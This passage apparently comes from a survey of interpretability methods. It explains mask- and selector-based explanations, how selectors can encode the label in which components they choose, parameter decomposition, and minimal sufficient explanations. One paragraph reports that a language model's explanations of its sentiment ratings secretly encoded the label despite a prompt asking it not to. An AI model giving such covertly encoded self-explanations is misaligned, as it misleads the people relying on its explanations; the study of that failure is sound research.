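In the "not bad film" example, the one-word explanation "not" had an $R^2$ of 0.36 under the original filler. Raising the limit on the number of words or lowering the penalty for each one does not help, because the explanation omits the interaction between "not" and "bad".

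We can add a term for the pair that is 1 when the review contains both words or neither, and 0 when it contains only one. The average output is 0.65 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so this term alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.64, well above that of the best single word. The pair term and "not" together reproduce all the outputs exactly.

The right pair is hard to find because a context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs. But if only a few interactions matter, Lasso can search for them too. Adding all the pairs less than doubles $\log d$, so the number of ablations need not grow much. Liaw and colleagues mention work by Kang and others that guarantees recovery of such interactions when they are few and randomly located.

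Pairs also make it harder to say how long an explanation is. The word "not" and the pair "not" and "bad" are each one term, but the pair takes more effort to understand. An analyst who allows pairs therefore has to decide whether a pair counts as one component or two towards the limit, or how much larger its penalty should be than that of a single component.

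## Training a selector or a mask

When the surrogate is linear, Lasso can find a short explanation with little computation. Lasso doesn't apply when the masked input runs through the network itself, and trying every set of components would take too much computation. Most researchers therefore let the entries of the mask take values between 0 and 1 and adjust them by gradient descent, as Fong and Vedaldi did for images. Others train a second network to produce the masks.

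### From a binary mask to a trainable one

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss changes when a mask entry moves slightly, and an entry that can only be 0 or 1 cannot move slightly. The usual solution gives each component a free number $\theta_i$ and turns it into a mask entry with the sigmoid function, $m_i = 1/(1+e^{-\theta_i})$, which always lies between 0 and 1. The masked input then blends each component with its reference:

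$$z_i = m_i x_i + (1-m_i)\, r_i .$$

The analyst minimises a fidelity loss plus a charge for what the mask keeps,

$$\min_\theta\; D\big(f(x), f(z)\big) + \lambda \sum_i m_i ,$$

where $D$ measures the distance between the two outputs, often by KL divergence. The second term is an L1 penalty, because it charges for the total size of the entries. After the search, the analyst keeps the entries above a threshold, or the $K$ largest.

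Thresholding the mask can remove a part that the model needs. Suppose a model recognises an object as long as one bright pixel keeps at least 40% of its brightness. With black as the reference, the penalty pushes that pixel's mask entry down to 0.4, the lowest value that preserves the output. A threshold of 0.5 then removes the pixel.

One way to reduce the problem is to draw random masks that are nearly binary. The *Gumbel-softmax* relaxation does this while keeping a usable gradient. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of keeping component $i$, the version for independent components, which *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) uses, draws

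$$m_i = \frac{e^{(\log \pi_i + G_{i1})/\tau}}{e^{(\log \pi_i + G_{i1})/\tau} + e^{(\log(1-\pi_i) + G_{i0})/\tau}},$$

where $G_{i0}$ and $G_{i1}$ are random noise of the form $-\log(-\log u)$, with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1. The temperature $\tau$ controls how close the result is to 0 or 1. With $\pi_i = 0.8$ and noise values of 0.2 for $G_{i1}$ and 0.5 for $G_{i0}$, the entry is 0.75 at a temperature of 1 and 0.99998 at a temperature of 0.1. Low temperatures make the masks more realistic but the gradients less reliable.

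An analyst can fit a mask to one input, or fit a single mask to many inputs from the same task, as researchers often do when looking for circuits. The first approach needs a new search for each input, and the second needs one for each task. A *selector* is a network that takes an input and outputs a mask for it in one pass. Training the selector over many inputs takes a lot of compute, but each later explanation takes very little.

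### L2X and INVASE

*Learning to Explain* (2018) introduced a selector called L2X and described it as the first method to explain a black-box model in real time. It looks for the $K$ components that are most informative about the model's output. The measure is *mutual information*, the amount by which knowing the chosen components $X_S$ reduces uncertainty about the output $Y$:

$$I(X_S; Y) = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(Y \mid X_S)\big].$$

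$H(Y)$, the uncertainty before we see any component, doesn't depend on the selection, so only the second term matters. Nobody knows $p(Y \mid X_S)$, however, because the original model accepts only complete inputs. L2X therefore trains a second network, the *predictor* $g_\alpha$, together with the selector $V_\theta$:

$$\max_{\alpha,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log g_\alpha\big(V_\theta(X,\zeta) \odot X,\; Y\big)\big].$$

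Here $Y$ is a class drawn from the original model's predicted probabilities, $\zeta$ is the random noise for sampling the mask, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so removed entries are replaced by a reference value of zero. For a fixed selection, no predictor can score higher on average than the true probabilities, so the objective is a lower bound on the quantity L2X is designed to maximise. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) similarly shows that L2X maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of a statistical model of the classifier's outputs.

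To choose $K$ components, L2X makes $K$ Gumbel-softmax draws, each of which puts most of its weight on one component. It then sets each component's mask value to the largest weight that component receives in any draw. Two draws may pick the same component, so the mask can contain fewer than $K$ components.

Covert and colleagues point out that the link to mutual information holds only if the original model outputs the true class probabilities and the predictor outputs the true probabilities given the chosen components alone. Joint training can break the second condition, as the next example shows.

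INVASE, which Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar published in 2019, replaces the limit of $K$ with a price per component. It also avoids relaxed masks. The selector gives each component a probability, the method draws a real binary mask $s$, and a predictor receives the input with zeros in the hidden positions. If $\ell(s)$ is the resulting loss including the price, and $\pi_\theta(s \mid x)$ the probability of drawing that mask, then

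$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_s\big[\ell(s)\big] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\ell(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(s \mid x)\big].$$

The right-hand side needs no derivative of the loss with respect to the mask. The method samples masks and makes those with a low loss more probable. This gradient is correct on average but noisy, so INVASE trains a third network on complete inputs and subtracts its loss from the predictor's.

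### How a selection can give away the answer

Suppose half of the reviews in a data set are positive, and every review begins with "This" and ends with "overall". The selector can keep only one word of each review. If it keeps the most informative word, such as "superb" or "dull", the predictor can give the right label a probability of 0.9, and the objective is $\log 0.9 = -0.105$.

Now suppose the selector keeps only the first word of every positive review, "This", and the last word of every negative one, "overall". The predictor soon learns that a word in the first position means "positive" and a word in the last position means "negative". It then gives the right label a probability close to 1, and the objective rises towards 0. Training therefore favours this selection, even though it explains every positive review with the word "This".

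The trick works because the selector reads the whole review, so it can learn to classify it and pass the label to the predictor through the position of the word it keeps. This is called *encoding*. The word itself is irrelevant, and the reader of the explanation doesn't know that its position conveys the label.

The theory behind L2X does not account for this. Its optimality theorem compares sets of components by $p(Y \mid X_S)$, the probability of the output given the values of those components. A predictor trained alongside the selector learns the probability given both those values and the fact that the selector chose them. In the example, each label has a probability of 50% given the word "This" alone, but the label is certain given that the selector chose that word.

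Limiting the number of components offers little protection, because there are 1,035 ways to choose two patches out of 46, enough to give each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes its own pair. Using realistic fillers instead of zeros doesn't help either if the predictor can distinguish original positions from filled ones.

A selector can also leave out a component that determines which others matter. Suppose a lending model uses income for applicants who have a job and savings for those who are retired. A full explanation has to include employment status. But if the selector keeps only income for the employed and only savings for the retired, the predictor can infer the status from which column is present. The selector can then omit the status without making the predictor less accurate, and an applicant would not learn from the explanation that her employment status determined how the model treated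 her.

### REAL-X and later tests for encoding

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) showed that L2X and INVASE can fail in both ways and proposed a remedy, REAL-X. It separates the two networks. The predictor $q$ learns from random masks that keep each component with probability 1/2, so the mask carries no information about the label. The selector then has to find components that help this predictor:

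$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(Y \mid X_S) - \lambda |S|\big].$$

In the example, a predictor trained on random masks was given "This" alone equally often from negative and positive reviews, so it outputs 0.5. The encoded selection then scores $\log 0.5 = -0.693$, well below the $-0.105$ for the informative word. In the lending example, a predictor given only the income cannot determine whether income matters for this applicant, so the selector scores higher by including employment status.

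| | L2X | INVASE | REAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of explanation | at most $K$ components | price per component | price per component |
| Gradient | Gumbel-softmax relaxation | sampled binary masks | sampled binary masks, with a relaxation to reduce noise |
| Masks that train the predictor | the selector's | the selector's | random |
| Hidden positions | zero | zero | a fixed mask value |

EVAL-X, a separate predictor also trained on random masks, scores the selections of any method. On the encoded reviews, accuracy would be 100% with the jointly trained predictor but 50% with EVAL-X, which exposes the problem.

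*Have We Learned to Explain?* tested REAL-X on synthetic data, handwritten digits and chest X-rays. In the synthetic data, REAL-X picked out the components that determine which others matter. On the images, EVAL-X predicted more accurately from REAL-X's selections than from those of the other methods. To check that the improvement didn't come from a better training procedure, the researchers built BASE-X, which copies REAL-X's gradient method and penalty but trains the two networks jointly. REAL-X still has an advantage in the comparison on EVAL-X, because its selector trains against a predictor of the same kind. The researchers also asked radiologists to rank explanations of enlarged hearts. These rankings are independent evidence of whether an explanation looks medically sensible, but a classifier may rely on something that a radiologist would ignore.

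Random masks also have a practical weakness, because they rarely leave only a few words. In a review of 100 words, a mask that keeps each word with probability 1/2 leaves fewer than 30 words only about once in 60,000 draws. Training therefore includes almost no selections as short as the five-word ones the predictor must evaluate. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on masked copies of text that kept as few as 5% of the words.

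Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath gave a general definition of encoding in 2024. An explanation encodes if the label depends on which components the selector chose, even given their values. They proved that EVAL-X and other existing scores don't always rank explanations that avoid encoding above those that encode. EVAL-X measures only how informative the kept words are, so a selection that keeps fairly informative words and also encodes the label in their positions can outscore one that keeps less informative words without encoding. Their own score, STRIPE-X, adds a penalty for encoding. They used it to test a language model's explanations of its sentiment ratings, and found that the explanations encoded the label even though the prompt asked the model to avoid this.

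### Noise masks and the problem of dimming

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, still train two networks together, one that generates a mask for each image and a ResNet-18 classifier that learns from both the masked and the complete image. They replace the hidden pixels with Gaussian noise that has the same mean and standard deviation as the image, which should be a less unusual input for the classifier than black patches.

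They also reject the L1 penalty, because a network can satisfy it by dimming the whole picture. A mask that sets every pixel to 0.29 costs exactly as much as one that keeps 29% of the pixels and hides the rest, yet it picks out nothing. Formby and colleagues instead specify how the mask's values should be distributed. They fit a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, to the values of each mask and penalise its KL divergence from a target:

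$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\text{Beta}(\alpha_f,\beta_f)\,\|\,\text{Beta}(0.2,\,0.5)\big).$$

The target has a mean of about 0.29, but most of its mass lies near 0 and 1. A uniformly dimmed mask with the same mean has no spread, so it incurs a large penalty. Four other terms encourage smooth masks, accurate predictions on the masked image, accurate predictions on the complete image, and similar internal representations of the two images.

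The table shows the share of images that each model classified correctly. The baseline is an ordinary ResNet-18.

| Data set | Baseline | New model, complete image | New model, masked image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.2% | 69.8% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 75.5% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| Lung CT | 72.0% | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| Brain MRI | 88.2% | 87.1% | 86.0% |
| Abdominal ultrasound | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

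Masking reduced accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-100. On images of objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, it raised accuracy to 60.0%, compared with 57.2% for the baseline. But the masks were not very sparse. In a test on 500 ImageNet photographs, their average value was about 0.5, well above the target's 0.29. On the ultrasound scans, removing the black border was enough to satisfy the sparsity term, so the mask often kept the whole scan and explained little.

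Formby and colleagues tested their method without any sparsity term, and the masks turned almost uniformly white. Their argument about dimming is convincing in principle, but they did not train a version with an L1 penalty, so the experiments don't measure how much the new penalty improves on the old one.

The researchers claim that the kept regions are sufficient for the prediction, because the classifier receives nothing else from the image. But the mask generator receives the complete image, and the classifier can detect the boundary between noise and photograph, so the shape of the mask could encode information about the class. The experiments don't rule this out. When the researchers restored pixels in order of importance, the masks did slightly better than a simple occlusion method (an average class probability of 57.5% against 57.2%), but this was measured with the classifier that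 had trained with those masks. An independent classifier trained on random masks, as in EVAL-X, would provide a better test.

### Learning attributions from ablations

Encoding requires a predictor that learns to interpret the selector's choices. A method can avoid encoding by running the original model on randomly masked inputs and learning to predict the results. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* does this with AT2, which estimates how much each part of a prompt influenced a language model's response.

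ContextCite fits a new surrogate to every response. AT2 instead learns one set of coefficients for the whole model and reuses it. It relies on attention weights, which record how strongly each attention head draws on each earlier token. Averaging these weights over all heads gives good attributions for some language models and very poor ones for others, because the heads do different jobs. AT2 gives head $h$ in layer $l$ its own coefficient $\theta_{lh}$ and scores part $i$ of the prompt as

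$$\tau_i = \sum_{l,h} \theta_{lh}\, a_{lh}(i),$$

where $a_{lh}(i)$ is the attention that the head pays to that part, averaged over the tokens of the response. For Llama-3.1-8B this means 1,024 coefficients.

To learn the token scores, the researchers took 2,000 training examples and made 32 ablated versions of each, every one with a random half of the tokens removed. They removed a token by making all attention heads ignore it, so they didn't need a filler to replace it. For each ablation, they computed the sum of the remaining tokens' scores and the logit of the probability that the model would still give its original response. Training maximises the correlation between the two.

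Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the language model, as many as fitting ContextCite-style surrogates to 2,000 responses with 32 ablations each. After training, AT2 scores a response in less than half the time of a single run. In tests on summaries, answers to questions and the written reasoning of a DeepSeek model, it did about as well as fitting a separate surrogate to each response with many ablations. It also did well when it learned its coefficients from a general collection of instructions rather than from the task itself.

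The researchers then used the scores to shorten prompts. In HotpotQA, each question comes with several passages, only two of them relevant. Keeping only the highest-scoring passages improved the answers more than selecting passages with a 32-ablation surrogate did. This shows that the scores are useful, though a passage that helps answer a question may not have influenced the original answer. AT2 also needs access to the attention weights, which rules out most commercial models.

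### Masks on parts of the network

The recipe for trainable masks works inside a network as well. The components are now attention heads or MLP blocks, and the usual choice is counterfactual ablation, with replacement values from an altered or "corrupted" prompt. If $A_j$ is the value of component $j$ on the original prompt and $A'_j$ its value on the corrupted one, the masked value is

$$\tilde A_j = m_j A_j + (1-m_j) A'_j .$$

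Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, use this to predict the circuit of a large language model from that of a smaller one. They start with an importance score for every component of the small model and multiply these scores by a matrix $W$, which has a row for each component of the small model and a column for each component of the large one. A sigmoid turns the results into a mask for the large model. They train $W$ by minimising

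$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{masked}}\big) + \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} m_j ,$$

where $n$ is the number of components in the large model. Without the second term, the solution would be to keep everything. Because $W$ learns from several tasks, it may also work on a task that it has never seen.

To evaluate a circuit, they keep the highest-ranked components and ablate the rest. A score of 0 means performance as bad as on the corrupted prompts, and 1 means the full model's performance. They average the score over circuits of different sizes. The table gives the results for multiple-choice questions. The "transferred" column shows the best of their training set-ups, and the "direct" column shows the standard procedure, which computes importance scores on the large model itself.

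| Small and large model | Untrained matrix | Transferred | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 1.07 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.37 | 1.13 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.28 | 0.33 | 1.13 |

The transferred circuits score about 0.5 in all three Llama rows. Shao and colleagues emphasise the first row, where the transferred circuit is as good as the direct one, but the direct method did badly on that row's 3B model and so was easy to match. The transfer is real, since shuffling the small model's scores or the columns of $W$ removed most of the benefit, but in the other rows it recovers at most half of what the direct method achieves.

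Whole attention heads may also be too coarse as components. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, split the weight matrices of GPT-2-small into *singular directions*. Any matrix is a sum of simple matrices of rank one, each of which looks for a single pattern in its input and writes a single pattern to its output:

$$W = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top} .$$

They attach a mask entry $m_k$ to each term and train the entries with a KL loss and an L1 penalty, again replacing what they mask with values from a corrupted prompt. They test this on three tasks: completing a sentence with the right name (the indirect object task from the tests of optimal ablation), choosing "he" or "she", and continuing a range of years such as "from 1732 to 17", where the second year must be later.

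| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Same answer as the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% |
| Pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% |
| Years | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% |

The masks for names and years have almost the same KL divergence and would seem equally good by that measure alone, but the masked model gave the full model's answer on only a third of the year prompts. One likely reason is that dozens of later years are acceptable and similarly probable, so a small change in the probabilities can change the top answer.

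The directions the mask keeps are sometimes easy to interpret. In a head that copies names, one direction gave positive values to names and negative values to action words such as "went", while another responded mainly to the first word of the text. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that a single head can perform several functions. But they acknowledge that preserving the output doesn't establish what each direction causes, and that they tested only one small, old model.

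### Parts that can go in any combination

The fidelity term in these methods tests the network at one setting of the mask. Parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into pieces, has a much stricter requirement. The output must stay the same when any combination of the pieces an input doesn't need is removed, wholly or partly.

To see why this is stricter, suppose piece A raises a word's score by 3 and piece B lowers it by 3.

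| Pieces kept | Change in the score |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0 |
| neither | 0 |
| A only | +3 |
| B only | −3 |

Removing either piece alone shifts the score by 3, but removing both changes nothing, so an ordinary mask with an L1 penalty will drop both and mark them as unused. Under the stricter rule, both are important because the output without one depends on the other.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turned this rule into a training method. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, as Ahmad and colleagues do, but they train the pieces instead of computing them by a fixed formula. A small network estimates the importance $g_c$ of piece $c$ for the current input, on a scale from 0 to 1. This number is not the mask. It sets the lower end of a range from which the method draws the mask at random:

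$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\, r_c, \qquad r_c \text{ uniform between 0 and 1.}$$

A piece with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 may shrink by any amount. The training loss contains the following terms:

- the difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces;
- the change in the network's output under the random masks, in all layers at once and in one layer at a time;
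- a penalty on the importances, $\sum_c |g_c|^p$, which plays the part of the sparsity term.

If the method gave A and B an importance of 0, their masks would vary independently and the score would shift by $3(m_A - m_B)$. The average squared error would be $9 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 1.5$, so training would push the importances up. An ordinary mask that sets both entries to 0 has an error of zero.

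The tests used small artificial networks with known mechanisms. In networks that store 5 features in 2 dimensions or 40 features in 10, the pieces pointed in the same directions as the true mechanisms, with a cosine similarity of 1.000, and their sizes were within about 3% of the correct values. An older method had made them about 10% too small. In a network that computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, the method found one piece of the input matrix for each function. These results depended on the strength of the penalty on importance. When the penalty was too low, a single input activated many pieces, and when it was too high, the importances fell below 1 and the reconstructed output became worse.

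*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) extends the method to a language model and explains why ordinary masks are not enough. A decomposition could contain a separate piece for each training input, which reproduces the right output for that input and is counted as important only there. Removing all the other pieces would then give a perfect output every time, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works. The stricter rule excludes it, because leaving in some of the other pieces would disturb the output. The rule also allows explanations to be combined: if one set of pieces explains the first input and another explains the second, the two sets together should still give the right output for both.

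Random masks can miss harmful combinations when there are many pieces. Suppose 10,000 supposedly unimportant pieces each shift a score by 0.01, half of them up and half down. Under random masks, the shifts mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.3. But removing only the 5,000 pieces that raise the score would lower it by 50. The 2026 version therefore also searches for the worst masks by gradient ascent and trains the pieces to withstand them.

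The language model had 67 million parameters and four layers. The method split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, 205 of these were important at each position in a text. The next table shows how well the decomposed model predicts text. The last column gives the share of its training computation that the original model had used when it reached the same loss as the decomposed model.

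| Pieces in place | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Keeping 205 of the nearly 10,000 pieces preserves most of the model's ability to predict text. But the loss is no better than it was an eighth of the way through training, so the pieces labelled unimportant evidently matter as a group.

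The search for the worst masks gave less encouraging results. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. At 20 steps, the model's text was not entirely nonsensical. Removing certain combinations of "unimportant" pieces therefore destroys the model's behaviour, and the strict rule holds only against a weak search.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their pieces with transcoders, which replace a layer with a wider one in which few units are active at a time. Their method reached the same loss with fewer active parts when each method used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared when both methods used the same objective, although their pieces were more robust to kinds of ablation not used in training.

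They count it as an advantage that they don't have to choose a reference for the network's internal values, but they still use zero as the reference for the weights when they shrink a piece of them towards it. Zero is a more natural reference for weights than for pixels, because the pieces add up to the original weights and setting one to zero leaves it out of the sum. The remaining network may still be in a state it never encountered in training.

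It is still an open question how robust a decomposition needs to be. A perfect score may not be desirable, since a thorough search can add up thousands of tiny effects that no reader would want in an explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, as a practical standard, that the decomposition should survive the ablations people are likely to perform when they study or edit the model. Someone who wants to delete a single piece could test that deletion directly on the texts that matter, but combining explanations from thousands of inputs would require much more robustness, which this decomposition may not have.

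## Demanding fidelity first and then the smallest explanation

A limit on length and a price per component both allow an explanation to give up fidelity for brevity. Some researchers reject this trade and treat fidelity as a requirement. An explanation has to preserve the model's output to a stated standard, and the best one is the smallest that does:

$$\min_S |S| \quad\text{subject to}\quad S \text{ is sufficient.}$$

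Here sufficiency is a condition that a set of components either meets or does not meet, rather than a score. The length of the explanation depends on how we define sufficiency.

### Three kinds of sufficient set

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) distinguishes three definitions of a sufficient reason. Let $c(x)$ be the class that the model assigns to the input $x$, $S$ the kept components and $\bar S$ the rest.

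- *Baseline* sufficiency: the class stays the same when one fixed reference $r$ replaces the rest, so $c(x_S; r_{\bar S}) = c(x)$.
- *Robust* sufficiency: the class stays the same for every replacement $z$ in a stated domain.
- *Probabilistic* sufficiency: the class stays the same with probability at least $\delta$ when the replacements come from a reference distribution.

Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least two of its three components are 1, and we want to explain its output for the input (1, 1, 1). Fixing any two components at 1 guarantees the output whatever the third one is, but fixing only one does not. Robust sufficiency therefore requires two components, and there are three equally small explanations. Someone who sees only the explanation containing the first two components may wrongly conclude that the third is irrelevant.

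The table shows the probability that the output stays 1 under other references, and the size of the smallest set if we require $\delta = 0.75$.

| Replacement for masked components | Keep none | Keep one | Keep two | Smallest set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 with probability 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 with probability 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 with probability 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1 | 0 |

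If we keep one component, the output changes only when both of the others are 0. If each of the others is equally likely to be 0 or 1, this happens a quarter of the time, so the output stays the same with probability $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. If each is 1 with probability 0.2, the output stays the same with probability only $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. The model and the input are the same in every row, so the reference alone determines whether the smallest explanation has two components, one or none. We therefore still have to choose a reference when we require fidelity.

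A robust set stays sufficient when we add a component, because fixing another component only rules out some of the replacements. The other two kinds of set can stop being sufficient. In the "not bad film" example, the review with both words masked scored 0.5, and keeping "not" lowered the score to 0.4. If the model labels scores of 0.5 or higher as positive, the empty set is sufficient and the set containing "not" isn't. A search that removes components until the output first changes can therefore stop before it reaches a smaller sufficient set.

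### Guarantees that cover every replacement

*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) computes robust sets with a logical solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or proves that none exist. The method translates the model into constraints, and the solver searches for an input that matches the original on the kept components but gets a different output. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the kept components form an *abductive explanation*.

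Their simpler algorithm starts with every component and goes through them one at a time, dropping each one if the solver proves that the rest still guarantee the output. This takes one solver call per component, and no component can be removed from the final set without losing the guarantee. But a smaller set may exist. Suppose a model outputs 1 when A is 1 or when B, C and D are all 1, and in the input all four are 1. If the algorithm tries A first, it drops A and then has to keep B, C and D, although A alone would have been enough.

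To find the smallest set, Ignatiev and colleagues learn from failed attempts. Whenever a candidate set fails, the solver supplies a counterexample, and the explanation has to contain at least one of the components that the counterexample changed. The algorithm then tries the smallest set that meets all such conditions so far. For the majority vote it runs as follows:

1. The empty set fails because of (0, 0, 0), so the answer must contain at least one component.
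2. The first component alone fails because of (1, 0, 0), so the answer must contain the second or the third.
3. The second alone fails because of (0, 1, 0), so the answer must contain the first or the third.
4. The third alone fails because of (0, 0, 1), so the answer must contain the first or the second.
5. No single component meets all these conditions. The algorithm tries the first two together, and the solver confirms that they guarantee the output.

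In the worst case, the number of calls grows exponentially with the number of components. Each call is also slow for a large network, which long limited this approach to small models. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) speeds it up by starting with a much smaller network, built so that any set sufficient for it is provably sufficient for the original. The method refines the small network until the explanation is minimal, and a user can stop early with a longer explanation that is still provably sufficient. *FAME* (2026) reports the first such explanations for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Its sets can be larger than necessary, but it includes a procedure for measuring how much larger they could be at worst.

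A guarantee over every replacement may also be stricter than users need. In tabular data, the replacements can produce impossible rows, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of employment. If the output changes only for such rows, the explanation has to include extra columns that make no difference for any real applicant.

### How hard it is to find the smallest set

Bassan and colleagues prove how hard the problem is for networks of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. In the table, $n$ is the number of components and $\epsilon$ is any positive number, however small.

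| Sufficiency | Finding the smallest set | Getting within a factor of it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | NP-complete | NP-hard for $n^{1-\epsilon}$ |
| Robust | $\Sigma_2^P$-complete | $\Sigma_2^P$-hard for $n^{1/2-\epsilon}$ |
| Probabilistic | NP$^{PP}$-hard | NP-hard for $n^{1-\epsilon}$ |

With a fixed reference, checking a proposed set takes one run of the model, but there are $2^n$ sets, and no known method always avoids an exponential search. Robust and probabilistic sufficiency are probably much harder because even checking one set is difficult. For robust sufficiency we have to search through the replacements, and for probabilistic sufficiency we have to compute the share of them that preserves the output.

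The results in the right-hand column are a bigger problem in practice, because an analyst might accept a set that is nearly the smallest. Keeping all $n$ components is always sufficient and gives a set at most $n$ times larger than necessary. With 10,000 pixels, $n^{0.99}$ is about 9,100, so even a guarantee slightly better than that of keeping the whole picture is unattainable in general.

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, had already proved similar results for yes/no inputs and uniformly random replacements. To prove the approximation result, they construct a model that encodes a logical puzzle, so that a short explanation exists only if the puzzle has a solution. Trained networks may be easier to explain than this constructed model. But unless the set a method finds is proved to be the smallest, a smaller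 one may exist.

### Anchors

The best-known method based on probabilistic sufficiency comes from the inventors of LIME. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule $A$, such as "the text contains 'not' and 'bad'", that holds for the input and meets the condition

$$P_{z \sim D(z \mid A)}\big[f(z) = f(x)\big] \ge \tau .$$

Here $f$ is the predicted class, and $D(z \mid A)$ is the distribution of altered inputs for which the rule still holds. The probability on the left is the rule's *precision*, and $\tau$ is usually 0.95. Unlike a linear surrogate, such a rule can capture the interaction between "not" and "bad", because it applies only when both words are present.

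The search adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most promising rules at each step. It estimates their precision by sampling, drawing most samples for the rules whose precisions are hardest to tell apart. It accepts a rule once a lower confidence bound on its precision exceeds $\tau$. Among the accepted rules, it chooses the one with the greatest *coverage*, the share of inputs to which the rule applies. Shorter rules tend to apply to more inputs, so this choice usually favours short explanations.

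Ribeiro and colleagues use a different reference for each kind of data. In text, they replace the other words with similar words of the same grammatical type. In tables, they sample the rest of the row as a whole. In images, they paste another picture over the masked patches, and they concede that the resulting distribution is quite unrealistic. For example, the network still labels an image of parts of a beagle underwater as "beagle" with over 90% confidence.

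Requiring high precision reduces coverage. On three tabular data sets with three models each, the rules' average precision on new rows was 93% to 100%, but their average coverage was only 1% to 29%. A rule can also become very long if the prediction is close to the decision boundary. When a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor needed nine of his twelve attributes. The length indicates that almost any change would have reversed the prediction. But as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge, the rule provides little other insight into the model, and a LIME explanation may be more useful in such a case.

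### Sufficient input subsets and rate-distortion explanations

*What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) uses baseline sufficiency, with each component's average as the reference. A *sufficient input subset* is a minimal set that keeps the model's output at or above a threshold. To find one, they repeatedly mask the component whose masking lowers the output least until everything is masked, then restore components in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. They keep masking after the output first falls below the threshold because it may rise again.

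The method then sets the first subset aside and looks for another among the remaining components. This can reveal several independent reasons for one decision, such as three phrases in a beer review that each support a high rating for aroma, but it cannot reveal subsets that overlap. In the majority vote with 0 as the reference, it would find one pair and miss the other two, because the remaining component would not be sufficient by itself.

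Macdonald and colleagues allow a gradual loss of fidelity instead of asking whether the class changes. They borrow the idea from data compression, where a shorter file means a less accurate copy. If $y$ is the input with random values outside $S$, the *distortion* and the smallest size that keeps it within a limit $\varepsilon$ are

$$D(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\tfrac12 (f(x) - f(y))^2\big], \qquad R(\varepsilon) = \min\{|S| : D(S) \le \varepsilon\}.$$

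For the majority vote with even odds, the distortion is 0.25 with no components, 0.125 with one and 0 with two. $R(\varepsilon)$ is therefore 2 when $\varepsilon < 0.125$, 1 when $0.125 \le \varepsilon < 0.25$, and 0 when $\varepsilon \ge 0.25$. The whole curve is more informative than a single explanation because it shows how much fidelity each extra component adds.

The exact problem is so hard that Macdonald and colleagues instead optimise a mask with entries between 0 and 1, with a penalty on how much it keeps. This no longer guarantees any particular level of fidelity. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021) extends the approach to audio and to simulations of cities. A later account in *The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) fixes the number of components and minimises the distortion, so it doesn't guarantee a level of fidelity either.

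### Networks trained to give concise reasons

Bassan and colleagues avoid the search by training a network to output an explanation along with its prediction. The network scores every component between 0 and 1, keeps those that score at least 0.5, and then runs again on the masked input. The training loss has three terms: one for accurate predictions, one for getting the same prediction from the masked input, and an L1 penalty on the explanation's size. The masked components can take a fixed value, random values, or the most harmful values that a short search finds, depending on which kind of sufficiency the developer wants.

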